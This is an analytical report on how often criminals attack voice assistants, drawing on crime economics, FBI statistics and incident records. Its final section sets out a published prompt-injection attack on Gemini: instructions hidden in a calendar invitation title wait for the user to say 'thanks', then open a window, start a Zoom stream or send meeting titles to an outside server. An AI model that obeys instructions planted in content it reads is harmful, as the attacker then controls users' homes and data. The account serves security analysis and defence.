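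These calculations take the gain as given. Herley thinks it is usually smaller than people assume: "Turning access into money is a lot harder than it looks." His main example is the stolen bank password. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and passes it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank catches them. The supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal, and passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts.

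Most spoken commands are further from cash than a bank password is.

A thief who orders goods through someone else's smart speaker has to come back for the parcel, because it goes to the owner's address. If the item would fetch $100 second-hand, one household in three overlooks Amazon's email and fails to cancel, and the thief reaches the parcel first half the time, his average gain is about $17 for two visits to the house. A thief who takes parcels already on doorsteps needs only one visit and no speaker.

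A criminal would gain more from orders if he were the seller. He could list a worthless product on a marketplace and use a video to make thousands of speakers order it. This is probably the most promising financial attack on a smart speaker, because the command reaches many homes cheaply and the attacker receives the payment directly, without visiting any home. However, the marketplace can easily undo the attack by refunding the buyers and holding back the seller's money, and it can identify the account that received the payment.

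An open door is worth more, since a burglar may leave with several thousand dollars' worth of goods. The value of the voice command, however, is only what he gains over entering through an unlocked window or forcing a door. Quiet entry reduces his risk of arrest and leaves no damage for neighbours to see, but he has to spend time outside the house with a laser. A thief gains even less from unlocking a linked car, since without the physical key he can take only what is inside.

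Calls offer the most direct route to money. A criminal can rent a premium-rate number, which charges callers a high rate and gives its owner a share, and then make other people's devices dial it. Herley mentions programs that ran up charges this way through dial-up modems and later reappeared as malware on mobile phones. A voice command could do the same, and it would suit a broadcast because even a dollar per home adds up over thousands of homes. However, a vendor that runs its own calling service can refuse to dial premium-rate numbers, and a telephone company can withhold the criminal's share once customers dispute their bills. Where neither does so, the criminal can profit without visiting the home, receiving a parcel or using a mule.

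A call to an ordinary number that the attacker controls would bring no income, but it would reveal which homes have speakers that respond to the attacker's commands. Herley argues that Nigerian scam emails are absurd because this puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes no time on the rest. A broadcast that told speakers to call one number would sort homes in much the same way. It would give the criminal a list of viable targets, but the police could try to trace the number.

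Messages are less useful to an attacker than they look. In the "I need money" example from Xia and colleagues, Sam might well believe a text from his friend's number, but his reply goes to the friend's phone, where the friend can read it. The text would also have to include instructions for paying someone else, which might make Sam suspicious. From then on, the attacker is running a scam by hand. In the best-known version, criminals use a hijacked account to tell the owner's friends that the owner is stranded abroad and needs help. Herley cites an estimate, now more than a decade old, that this scam earned criminals $10 million a year worldwide.

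A bank transfer could be worth more. But even if a real bank accepted spoken instructions, a thief would still have to move the money somewhere the bank could not retrieve it, a problem that already limits the use of stolen passwords.

The remaining attacks are nuisances, such as playing music at three in the morning or setting a thermostat to 90 degrees, and they earn a criminal nothing. Burger King is the only party on record that may have profited, through publicity, from a command sent to many devices at once.

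### Easier crimes

A criminal compares an attack with other uses of his time, so meeting the profit condition is not enough. In 2025, victims of internet crime filed just over a million complaints with the FBI and reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The averages in the table are losses divided by complaints, and a dash marks a gap in the comparison.

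| Crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise, in which a criminal tricks a company into sending a payment | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Account takeover | About 4,700 | $359.7 million | $76,500 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| SIM swap, in which a criminal takes over a phone number | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |
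| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,130 |
| Distress calls from a supposed relative | – | Over $5 million | – |

These averages differ from the E{*G*} in Herley's condition because they leave out failed attempts, which are far more numerous. They also depend on what people chose to report. Herley has criticised widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses as badly inflated, but he was objecting to bad statistics, whereas the FBI's totals come from individual complaints. Phishing probably looks less lucrative here than it is, because a victim whose password is stolen may report the resulting loss under another heading.

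Even so, phishing could bring in far more than a voice order worth $17. If one phishing email in 100,000 led to the average reported loss, a million emails would bring in about $11,000, and the sender could work remotely. The crimes with the largest losses also avoid reversible payments by persuading the victim to send the money. More than half of all reported losses, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall.

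Cloned voices offer the clearest comparison, because criminals already use them to deceive people. In a distress scam, the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble and pays for bail or a hospital bill. Laboratory attacks on voice matching use the same kind of technology against machines. A frightened grandfather who recognises the voice can drive to the bank, buy gift cards or hand cash to a courier, whereas Alexa can order goods such as batteries. Reported losses are still modest. Victims attributed over $5 million in losses to distress scams in 2025, and businesses lost more than $30 million to email-compromise schemes that involved AI, some of which may have used cloned voices as well as generated text. The FBI says many victims never realise that AI played a part.

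### How often criminals use a known weakness

Data on ordinary software suggest that voice assistants are not unusual in having many demonstrated attacks and few criminal ones, so the scarcity of criminal attacks may not need a special explanation.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the observation that criminals on the web had used about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases, or 0.2%. They explain it by the cost of writing an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw. Once an attacker has one that works, a second is worth writing only if it reaches enough new machines. In their model the best time to bring in the new exploit is

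*T*\* = (1/*δ*) ln[*C*/*r* − *δ*Δ*N*/(*λ* + *δ*)],

where *C* is now the cost of developing it, *r* the revenue from each compromised machine, Δ*N* the number of machines it reaches that the old exploits do not, *λ* the rate at which owners install patches, and *δ* the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The wait gets longer as development costs rise, and shorter as revenue per machine or the number of new victims rises. If the new method reaches nobody new, the attacker keeps postponing it while the old one still pays.

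They tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of the 2.3 million observations pairs an earlier attack with a later one on the same kind of system. As the model predicts, attackers generally used one exploit per software version. The exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was little more than a copy of the first with the variable names changed. When the paired attacks were 1,000 days apart, about a fifth still used the same exploit.

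The evidence covers only attacks that Symantec's products recognised on its customers' machines, from around 2009 to 2012. The regression accounts for little more than a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. Allodi and colleagues concede that other causes could produce the same pattern, such as only a handful of people having the skill to write exploits, although they think the busy underground trade in attack tools counts against that explanation.

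Under the model, a new attack on voice assistants has to reach victims whom existing attacks miss. A laser mostly gets a burglar into homes that he could enter by other means, and a hijacked speaker gives an online thief less than the password he already has. Both attacks have a small Δ*N*, so criminals have little reason to adopt them yet.

Newer figures cover more sources and support the same conclusion. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which evidence of criminal or other hostile use first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in those months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. His employer, the security company VulnCheck (2026), found that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year, even though demonstration code was widely available. The figures for recent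 flaws will rise, because evidence often turns up months or years later. One-third of the 495 flaws were in software for managing websites, which attackers can reach from anywhere, and this fits Herley's argument about scale.

If researchers have published 20 distinct ways to command somebody else's assistant, and criminals adopt each with a probability of 1.4%, the chance that they use none of them is 75%. At 2.7%, it is 58%. The absence of attacks would be surprising, with a chance below 5%, only if criminals adopted about one published method in seven. The number 20 is a guess and the methods are not independent, but no reasonable change to either assumption would make the absence of attacks surprising.

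A fair base rate for Alexa could be several times 1.4%, because most published software flaws are in obscure products, whereas tens of millions of homes have an assistant, and popular software tends to attract more attacks. Detection also differs. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as bait, and 79 different sources were each the first to report at least one of the 495 flaws, but smart speakers have no comparable network of observers. Documented criminal use of demonstrated attacks is normally scarce, but a lack of reports is weaker evidence that criminals aren't using a flaw when the flaw is in an assistant rather than a web server.

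### Why criminals rarely attack the model itself

Hidden commands that fool a speech recogniser are an example of adversarial machine learning, in which researchers craft inputs that cause a trained model to make mistakes. Many of the methods compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the model's output. The few studies of real attackers mostly agree.

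Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers and practitioners but could not identify an attacker who computed gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats their slogan, "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relied on that finding for systems that watch networks for intruders. It explains that an outsider cannot see inside the deployed model or easily send it test inputs, while crude changes that need no knowledge of the model are simple to make. Testing is easier with voice assistants, because anyone can buy a smart speaker and experiment on it at home.

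*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases described as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Some of the attacks would not have given a real criminal what he wanted. Others could largely have been dealt with by an ordinary precaution outside the model, such as limiting who sees its predictions. Academics carried out others without malice, and it was unclear who would want to repeat them. The laser attack on a smart speaker could belong in that last group, although a burglar might conceivably want to use it.

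*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) states that security staff give little priority to sophisticated attacks on systems that use machine learning, because actual adversaries use simple methods. That is a sensible use of a budget, but it means few people are looking for sophisticated attacks, which weakens the evidence that there are none.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) disagrees, stating that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. The two positions are compatible if the frequent attacks are the simple ones. Garrity's data fit this reading. He lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. VulnCheck watched intruders break into Langflow through ordinary software flaws, without needing to fool a model, then steal login details and install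 software to mine cryptocurrency. By analogy, a criminal who wanted something from an assistant would look first for the account password, which is how the intruders in the camera cases got in.

### Offenders who do not need a profit

Herley limited his argument to crimes for money and left open who is most at risk from other crimes. An offender who wants revenge, amusement or information can avoid two of the hardest steps in a crime for money. He has nothing to convert into cash, because access is his goal, and if he already has one person in mind, he does not have to search thousands of homes for a viable target. Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the Symantec study, call such an offender a "dedicated" attacker. They doubt that anyone can build a general model of these people, whose motives are unpredictable and who leave little data.

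Effort still matters to attackers who want something other than money. Allodi and colleagues count admiration on hacker forums as a form of revenue, and a man who wants to frighten his former girlfriend also prefers the easy way. So if low profit and high effort keep command attacks rare, the known cases should mostly involve motives other than money, and the offenders should use the easiest route available.

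The cases fit on both counts. Nine of the ten incidents in the table had a motive other than money. Of the two people who spoke to an assistant, one wanted flour and the other wanted a reaction. Nobody in the table used ultrasound, a laser or an adversarial recording. The one thief who was after money targeted the apps on a stolen phone, and the others shouted, signed in with a password or used access the owner had given them.

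The match in motives is weak support, because the public record over-represents offenders who make their presence known. The match in methods is better evidence, because a harasser who used a laser would still want a reaction, and his victims would probably have reported something so strange.

The model fits spies worst. Somebody who wants to listen to one particular executive, dissident or spouse may want access to that home however much effort it takes, and T/d is irrelevant to him. Anyone who can talk to the person's speaker unobserved can easily use it to open a call. The empty record may be partly due to competition from hidden recorders and phone spyware, which follow the target more reliably. But Herley's condition gives a spy no reason to abstain, and successful spying produces no complaints.

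Many people also have such motives. The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment and stalking in 2025, with an average reported loss of about $1,300. Of these, 763 mentioned AI, so at least some offenders adopt new tools. If one complaint in 1,000 had involved a spoken command to the victim's assistant, that would have been about 22 cases in the United States in one year, more than twice the number of entries in the whole table. The economic models don't make that rate implausible.

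## Logs, crime statistics and incident databases: what would be noticed and reported

If 22 American harassers a year gave commands to their victims' voice assistants, the FBI's figures would not show it. The bureau sorts complaints into categories such as phishing, SIM swapping and harassment, and it appears to have none for commands given to somebody else's smart speaker. Its files could therefore contain such cases that nobody has counted.

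An attack becomes a public case only after several steps. Someone in the household must notice that something happened and suspect a person rather than a malfunction. They must then find the evidence and take it to the assistant's maker or the police, and somebody there, or a journalist, must recognise it as an attack and publish it. The probability that an attack is reported is the product of the probabilities of these steps, so it is small if any one of them is small.

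Suppose a burglar uses ultrasound to open a family's garage through their Echo at 2:10 on a Tuesday afternoon and steals a bicycle.

### What the Echo would have recorded

When an Echo wakes in an empty room, its light comes on for a few seconds, and after that the main evidence is on Amazon's servers. The account holder can open a history in the Alexa app that, according to Amazon, contains the audio the device sent, Alexa's transcript of it, and Alexa's response. The history also includes false wakes. The audio starts a fraction of a second before the wake word.

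An inaudible command should look ordinary in this history, because the microphone turns ultrasound or laser light into a normal speech signal. The transcript would read "open the garage door", and an owner who played the recording should hear a voice saying those words, even though a person standing beside the speaker would have heard nothing. The table extends this reasoning to other delivery channels. Its entries are inferred from how the attacks work, not from real customers' logs.

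| How the command arrived | Transcript | Sound on playback | What the owner might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech through a window | The command | A stranger, perhaps faint | Somebody was outside |
| Ultrasound or laser | The command | A voice, possibly synthetic | No obvious explanation |
| Garbled speech or doctored music | The command | Noise or music | Alexa misheard something |
| Imitation of the owner's voice | The command | The owner | A request the owner has forgotten |
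| Accidental activation | A fragment or a whole request | Television or conversation | Alexa misheard something |

Amazon's and Google's online logs of speaker activations are fairly complete. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television programmes to a group of smart speakers and filmed their lights. On the Amazon and Google speakers, the camera and the online log agreed on between 96.4% and 99.3% of the false activations, depending on the device. The camera caught four activations that were missing from the log, and in three of those cases the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio anyway. If the logs miss attacks at a similar rate, only a few attacks would go unrecorded.

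The researchers had no such log to consult for Apple's HomePod. *The smart home*, a textbook chapter for investigators, explains that a HomePod sends requests under an anonymous identifier instead of the customer's Apple ID, so Apple most likely could not find one household's recordings. This protects the owner's privacy but leaves a victim with less evidence.

How long the evidence lasts depends on a setting. Ganti's *Alexa Keeps Your Recordings Indefinitely Unless Manually Deleted* reports that Amazon once told an American senator, Chris Coons, that it kept recordings and transcripts until customers deleted them. According to TechRadar's *Every Alexa privacy setting and how to change them*, customers can keep everything, have it deleted automatically after three or 18 months, or tell Amazon not to save audio. If they choose not to save audio, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days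 after the last request in a conversation. The family could then read, for about a month, that somebody had asked for the garage to open, but they could not hear whose voice it was.

*The smart home* warns investigators that nobody can recover what a user has deleted from an Alexa account, but Amazon says it may still hold records of the actions Alexa took. Amazon also says that Alexa does not support spoken deletion requests "in all circumstances", which implies that it supports them in some. An attacker might therefore be able to tell Alexa to erase the recording, while a record of the garage door opening might remain on a server that the family cannot see.

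Attackers can target the voice history itself. According to Loynds, the security company Check Point found a flaw in 2020 that could have exposed a customer's voice history to an attacker who persuaded the customer to click a link.

### Finding one entry among thousands

The log is useful only if someone reads it. Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed one Italian user, an adult with Down syndrome, for nine months and counted roughly 600 to 850 exchanges in most months. At that rate, 18 months of history would hold between 10,800 and 15,300 entries. One person's habits are weak evidence about the average household, but they give an idea of how much there would be to read.

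The family in the example can search more easily because they know the bicycle disappeared on Tuesday. The time of day can also help. Senette's participant spoke to Alexa mostly around midday and in the early evening, so a command at three in the morning would have stood out. But a household that has lost nothing has no reason to search.

People also tend not to react when an assistant behaves oddly. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) covers 2,552 exchanges between older adults and Alexa during a month-long home study. Participants reacted to 15.6% of the 154 speech recognition errors and to 14.3% of the 406 cases in which Alexa heard the words correctly but handled them badly. Some may have noticed an error and ignored it. But these were wrong answers to requests they had just made, and a command from someone else would be easier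 to miss.

A strange log entry usually has a harmless explanation, such as a device mistaking television dialogue for its wake word. Dubois and colleagues recorded up to 0.95 false activations per hour of television in the worst case. An Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" produced 53 distinct false activations over two passes through 134 hours of television, or between 0.2 and 0.4 an hour. At that rate, a home with the television on for four hours a day would see 24 to 48 a month. Devices set to "Alexa" had fewer. The tests took place in 2019 and 2020, and the software may have improved since, but no newer measured rate seems to be available.

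Voicebot's *voice assistants very prone to accidentally waking up* (2020) cites a 2018 survey in which nearly half of smart-speaker owners said they woke the assistant by accident at least once a week, and 28.5% said it happened daily.

A transcript is little help in telling an accident from an attack. In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav of Samsung's American research laboratory describe television dialogue that happens to resemble a wake word. The software transcribes it cleanly and completely, and the assistant carries out the request. Human annotators judged 1,309 of the 3,667 exchanges with a commercial assistant in their test set to be unintended. They used the set to evaluate a filter, so the proportion is not an estimate for ordinary homes.

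An owner who blames a strange log entry on a glitch is nearly always right. If each device woke by accident once a week and one device in 33,000 were attacked each year, there would be about 1.7 million accidental activations for every attack. A request to open the garage is much more suspicious than a stray request for music, because accidents rarely produce a complete and useful command. But even if an attack were 1,000 times as likely as an accident to produce such an entry, the odds would still favour an accident by about 1,700 to one. Only evidence from outside the log, such as a missing bicycle, could make an attack the more likely explanation.

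Companies and courts also have established terms for accidental recordings. On 13 October 2026 a federal court in California approved a $68 million settlement of claims that Google's devices had recorded people after "False Accepts", according to National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT'LL BE 68 MILLION!*. The speaker's history may also suggest an accident, since the portal shown in *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) included recordings that the speaker had originally mistaken for queries.

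### The burglar whose voice was in the app

In July 2017 a woman in Gloucester, Massachusetts, told police that someone had entered her apartment three times in a week through a ground-floor screen at the back. Lamont (2017), in *Mass. 9-year-old faces larceny charges after Amazon's Alexa records his voice*, lists the missing items as including an iPhone, a charger, cash, an Echo and an Amazon package taken after delivery. The Alexa app on the woman's phone had a recording of a voice that she thought belonged to the nine-year-old boy next door.

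Two officers questioned the boy with his mother's permission. He first said he did not know what they were talking about, then confessed to all three break-ins. He showed them where he had hidden the stolen things, including one in a box in the victim's own kitchen. He said he could not find the $46 he had taken, but an officer found exactly that amount in a sneaker in a closet. The police returned most of the property and kept the Echo, which had been left outdoors and ruined, as evidence. The boy faced charges in juvenile court.

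None of the accounts reports what the boy said to Alexa. *Child Burglar Identified From Amazon Alexa Voice Recording* supposes that he spoke the wake word and asked a question. If so, a burglar made a request to his victim's assistant during a break-in, which is close to a malicious command attack, but nobody described it that way. Associated Press (2017) reported charges of breaking and entering and larceny, and mentioned the assistant only as a source of evidence.

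The case shows that a log can identify an intruder, but the circumstances were unusually helpful. The woman had lost valuables, so she had a reason to look. She knew about the recordings, though *Child Burglar Identified From Amazon Alexa Voice Recording* says few owners did. Her account had kept the audio, and she recognised the voice. If the burglar had played a synthetic voice, she would not have recognised him, though she could still have seen from the log entry when he was there. A local newspaper then obtained the police report, and the story spread across the country because the evidence was novel.

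### Telling the company or the police

Customers can say "Alexa, report an issue", and Amazon then keeps a copy of the transcript and related information. A complaint about a garage door opening would be among what are presumably many complaints about misheard requests. Amazon's staff also review what the company calls an extremely small sample of exchanges to judge whether Alexa understood people correctly. An attack in that sample would look like a correctly handled request, because Alexa heard "open the garage door" and opened it.

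Companies hold the data that would best show whether safeguards stop attacks or nobody tries them. Amazon, Apple and Google regularly publish counts of government requests for customer data, but none appears to publish how often assistants reject a PIN or a voice, or how many customers complain about a command that nobody in the home gave.

Such counts look feasible. Saraswat and colleagues automatically pick out likely mistakes from what the customer does next, such as cancelling a request or telling the assistant "I didn't ask you". A total would mix attacks with accidents, but a sudden rise in cancelled requests to unlock doors would be worth investigating. Their system could also leave little trace of an attempted attack. When its filter decides that an activation was unintended, it suppresses the request without telling the user, so the victim would have nothing to report. To learn from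 suspected mistakes, the system stores an abstract description of the sound, without audio or words.

The police are a better route when something is missing, although American households report only about half of burglaries, according to the national survey that asks people about crimes against them. A victim who owns the account can show officers the recordings on a phone, as the woman in Gloucester did. Without the account holder's help, police have a harder time getting recordings. After two women were stabbed to death in New Hampshire in January 2017, police seized the Echo from the house, but prosecutors still needed a judge to order Amazon to release any recordings, according to ABA Journal's *Judge orders Amazon to provide Echo recordings in double homicide case*.

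*The smart home* explains why seizing the speaker is not enough. The device holds items such as alarms, Wi-Fi details and logs that its user cannot open, but the conversations are in the online account. Investigators also have to establish who made a request, which a transcript alone does not show. Police will do this work for a double killing, but probably not for a stolen bicycle.

### Where a case would be filed

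If the family reports the theft and suspects the Echo, the event could enter several kinds of official and unofficial record. The table shows where it would probably end up.

| Record | What it collects | Where the garage burglary would go |
|---|---|---|
| American police statistics | Offences, with a note of whether a burglar used force | Burglary without force |
| FBI internet-crime complaints | Complaints from victims, by type of scheme | Probably nowhere, unless the victim files one |
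| Catalogues of software flaws | Defects in particular products | The defect, if there is one, but not the burglary |
| Catalogues of exploited flaws | Defects that attackers have used | The defect, if someone traces the burglary to it |
| AI incident databases | Published accounts of harm | A separate entry, after press coverage |

Police figures would not distinguish a garage opened by a spoken command from one the family forgot to close. The American system has a code for offenders suspected of using computer equipment, but it is far too broad to single out voice commands.

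Catalogues of software flaws miss some attacks for a different reason. The Echo flaw that Esposito reported has an entry and a severity score because it was a specific defect that Amazon could correct. Someone who shouts a command through a window exploits no defect, since the speaker accepts any voice by design. The American cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited ones only if the flaw has an official identifier, attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy. A microphone's response to ultrasound might never meet the last condition, even if criminals exploited it every week.

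AI incident databases come closest to having a suitable category, since both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would count a completed theft. But both depend largely on published reports, so they organise the public record without adding much to it. This kind of attack also has no standard label, so anyone searching the databases would have to know which words the journalist had used.

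News outlets can also publish false reports. In 2017 they credited first a Google Home and then an Alexa device with calling the emergency services during a domestic assault. *Child Burglar Identified From Amazon Alexa Voice Recording* recounts that Amazon later confirmed that Alexa could not make such calls. Journalists evidently like stories about smart speakers and crime, so they would be more likely to report a real attack if they heard of one.

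### A rough reporting probability

Nobody has measured how likely an attack on a voice assistant is to be reported. The figures below are invented, and each is the chance that a step happens if all the previous ones have. The second column is for a hypothetical attack in which someone uses the victim's speaker to place a call and listen in.

| Step | Garage burglary | Eavesdropping call |
|---|---|---|
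| The household notices something | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Someone suspects a command from outside | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| They find the entry in the history | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| They tell the company or the police | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Someone recognises the method and publishes it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Reporting probability** | **About 0.01** | **0.001** |

The family would easily notice the garage burglary but has little reason to connect it with the Echo, and only about one such burglary in 100 becomes public. For the call, the figure is about one in 1,000, mainly because nobody notices it.

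Esposito's home test is a weak check on the second row, since only one of his six participants became suspicious enough of a false Alexa to restart the speaker. The last row is the least certain, because a company may recognise an attack and fix the weakness without announcing it.

### What an empty record can rule out

A reporting probability turns the absence of cases into an upper limit on the number of attacks. Let *M* be the number of device-years, meaning the number of devices multiplied by the years they were in use, and let *r* again be the reporting probability. If each device suffers *a* attacks a year on average, the expected number of published cases is *arM*. If attacks and reports happen independently, the chance of seeing none is

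*e*^(−*arM*).

The upper bound is the largest *a* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. That happens when *arM* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

*a* ≤ 3/(*rM*).

Americans had reportedly bought 50 million Echo devices by about 2019, which would amount to 100 million device-years in two years. With *M* at 100 million and every attack reported, an empty record is compatible with at most three attacks. If only one in 1,000 becomes public, the limit is 3,000, or one attack a year for every 33,000 devices, the rate assumed earlier in comparing attacks with accidents. Including later years and other countries would raise *M* and lower the maximum rate per device, but the maximum total would still be 3/*r*.

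The record is not quite empty, because of the man who told the Colemans' Alexa to play a song in Fort Worth. With one published case, the upper limit solves

*e*^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05,

where *m* is the expected number of published cases. The solution is about 4.74.

| Reporting probability | Upper limit on attacks, no published case | Upper limit, one case | Best estimate, one case |
|---|---|---|---|
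| 1 | 3 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 47 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 474 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,744 | 1,000 |

One case raises the upper limit by just under 60% and the best estimate from zero to 1/*r*.

But the Fort Worth case should not set the estimate for every kind of attack. The intruder swore at the couple through a camera, so the chance that such an incident becomes public must be far higher than one in 1,000. If that chance is one in 20, the best estimate is 20 such incidents and the upper limit is about 95. For ultrasound, lasers and secret calls, there are still no published cases, and the upper limit is 3,000 if *r* is 0.001. The search may also have missed a story in a local paper or another language, and that possibility lowers *r* for every kind of attack.

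A lack of published cases is very strong evidence against mass attacks. If an online video made 100,000 speakers obey a hidden command and one household in 1,000 got its story into print, there should be about 100 published cases, and the chance of none would be negligible. Even if only one household in 100,000 did so, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one published case.

Suppose that 20 people a year have a speaker secretly turned into a listening device, and that each case has a 0.001 probability of being published. There is then a 98% chance that no case is published in a given year. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that this spying was happening would lower that estimate to 49.5% after one year without a published case, and only to about 45% after ten.

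The formula's assumption that reports are independent makes mass attacks look easier to hide than they are. After one household goes public, others can check their own histories, and many accounts will still hold recordings from months earlier. Companies can also search for the same request arriving at many homes at the same moment. A hidden campaign therefore becomes easier to uncover as it grows, even if each victim is unlikely to suspect anything.

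Profitable campaigns also leave traces that can be noticed even if no one suspects a voice command. A dishonest marketplace seller who wanted $1 million and made $20 per order would need 50,000 orders. If one customer in 100 asked for a refund, the marketplace would have 500 refund requests involving one seller. Its investigators could then check how those orders were placed and find that all of them had apparently been made by voice. A telephone company would see a similar cluster if thousands of homes called the same premium-rate number. The low reporting probabilities in the table are therefore a poor guide to large frauds, and underreporting does not convincingly explain why there is no sign of one.

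Losses are a less reliable signal in burglaries. At the usual reporting rate, a gang that opened 200 garages a year by laser would produce only about 100 police reports, spread over many towns and among the hundreds of thousands of burglaries that American police record each year. The families would know that something was missing but might not know how the thief got in. Police could still discover the method by arresting someone with the equipment in his car. The chance of that rises with every job, so a gang that stopped after five garages could easily escape notice.

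A person who spies on one former partner or business rival through a voice assistant leaves no refund requests, stolen goods or second victim with a matching story. The evidence would be one entry in one account's history, which the spy can delete if he is the account holder.

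## Tests and field data on assistants that carry out tasks on their own

To spy through somebody's Alexa, an attacker has usually had to get a spoken command to its microphone. The newest assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. These agentic assistants can read mail and calendars, plan several steps and act in other companies' apps. An attacker can hide an instruction in something the assistant reads, and can be in another country when it takes effect.

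### What the newest assistants can do

Amazon launched Alexa+ in 2025 and released it across the United States in early 2026, after almost a year of tests. According to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, it uses language models from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic and connects to Ticketmaster, Uber, Grubhub and OpenTable. A customer could in principle ask it to buy concert tickets, reserve a table and order a car for the same evening. For takeaway orders, it can use the address and payment method the customer has saved with Amazon, according to BGR's *The Newest Amazon Alexa+ Upgrade Comes With 5 New Features*.

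Amazon has kept adding such features. In July 2026 it announced Amazon Wallet, a feature for voice purchases, and new ways for outside services to connect to Alexa+, according to iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026). In October, Wilmot's *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (2026) reported that Echo speakers could also book holidays.

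BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* describes how a customer can dictate a whole routine in one sentence, such as locking the door, switching off the lights and lowering the thermostat at ten every night, and Alexa+ then sets it up and runs it. A stranger who got Alexa+ to accept a single request might therefore be able to create an action that repeats for weeks.

Engadget reports that early Alexa+ users complained of slow replies, trouble hearing and faulty memory, and had to double-check its work. An attacker who needs Alexa+ to complete several steps correctly faces the same unreliability.

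Google's counterpart, Gemini, already had many of these abilities when Nassi, Cohen and Yair set out to attack it in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). In early 2025 it could read a user's Gmail, calendar and files, control lights, thermostats and locks through Google Home, and open other apps on Android phones.

### A calendar invitation that opened a window

In Gemini, a program called the orchestrator talks to the user, plans the steps and calls on specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the smart home. As a precaution, Google allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent and kept each agent's working material private to that agent. But an agent's answer still went back to the orchestrator, and that answer could contain text written by a stranger.

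The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title begins with text that imitates the end of a list of events, followed by instructions to Gemini. Nothing happens until the victim asks something like "what are my next events?" The calendar agent then returns the titles, and the orchestrator reads the instructions along with them.

The instructions tell Gemini to wait until the user says "thanks", "sure" or "great" and then open the window through Google Home. The delay gets around Google's precaution, which stops the calendar agent from starting the smart-home agent but lets the orchestrator do so when it answers the user's next message. When the victim thanks Gemini for reading out the calendar, the window opens.

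With variations on this method, Nassi and colleagues also switched on a boiler and the lights, deleted a calendar event and made the assistant read out abuse. On Android phones they started a Zoom meeting that streamed video of the user, and opened a web page that revealed the phone's rough location from its IP address. They sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server by adding them to the end of a web address. They could also put the instructions in the subject line of an email.

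The study tested real products, which makes it the most relevant one on agentic assistants in the home. But the researchers attacked only their own accounts and did not report how often each attack failed. They list 14 scenarios but describe no separate experiment for phishing, planted disinformation or an email worm. For these, they argue from their other demonstrations or cite earlier work.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks the Zoom attack into the stages used to analyse ordinary malware and identifies two more limits on it. The hidden instruction takes effect only if the victim asks about the calendar, which nobody can guarantee, and the attacker had no channel for sending further orders.

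The invitation must also reach the calendar. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply to the email. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default, and they point out that the stricter settings would not stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend who is already a known sender. Such people account for most of the documented misuse of smart-home devices.

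### An easy attack and a likely one

Nassi and colleagues rated most of the attacks "very likely" and 73% of the threats as high to critical risks. The likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack scored 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge (the attacker needs an email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user has to do. These scores average 2.5, and "very likely" starts at 2.4.

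All six scores measure how easy the attack is, not whether anybody would gain from it. An open window in Tel Aviv might be useful to a burglar standing outside, but not to a thief abroad, however easily he can open it. "Very likely" is therefore a good claim about feasibility, but it does not predict how many people will try the attack.

The researchers also estimated that a full set of defences would lower the scores to 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. The average of 1.17 is just under 1.2, so it counts as "unlikely", but one more point on any factor would have moved the rating up a class. The estimate rests on judgement, since the researchers did not build the defences and attack them.

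Google learned of the attacks on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. It called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos. It still gave the work high priority. It extended user confirmation to risky actions that involve personal data, device control or switching between apps, improved its detection of suspicious links, and added a classifier to detect malicious instructions in content. Google said that it reran the original prompts and many variations, and that the defences reached all users before the paper came out. It did not publish a success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many variations still work.

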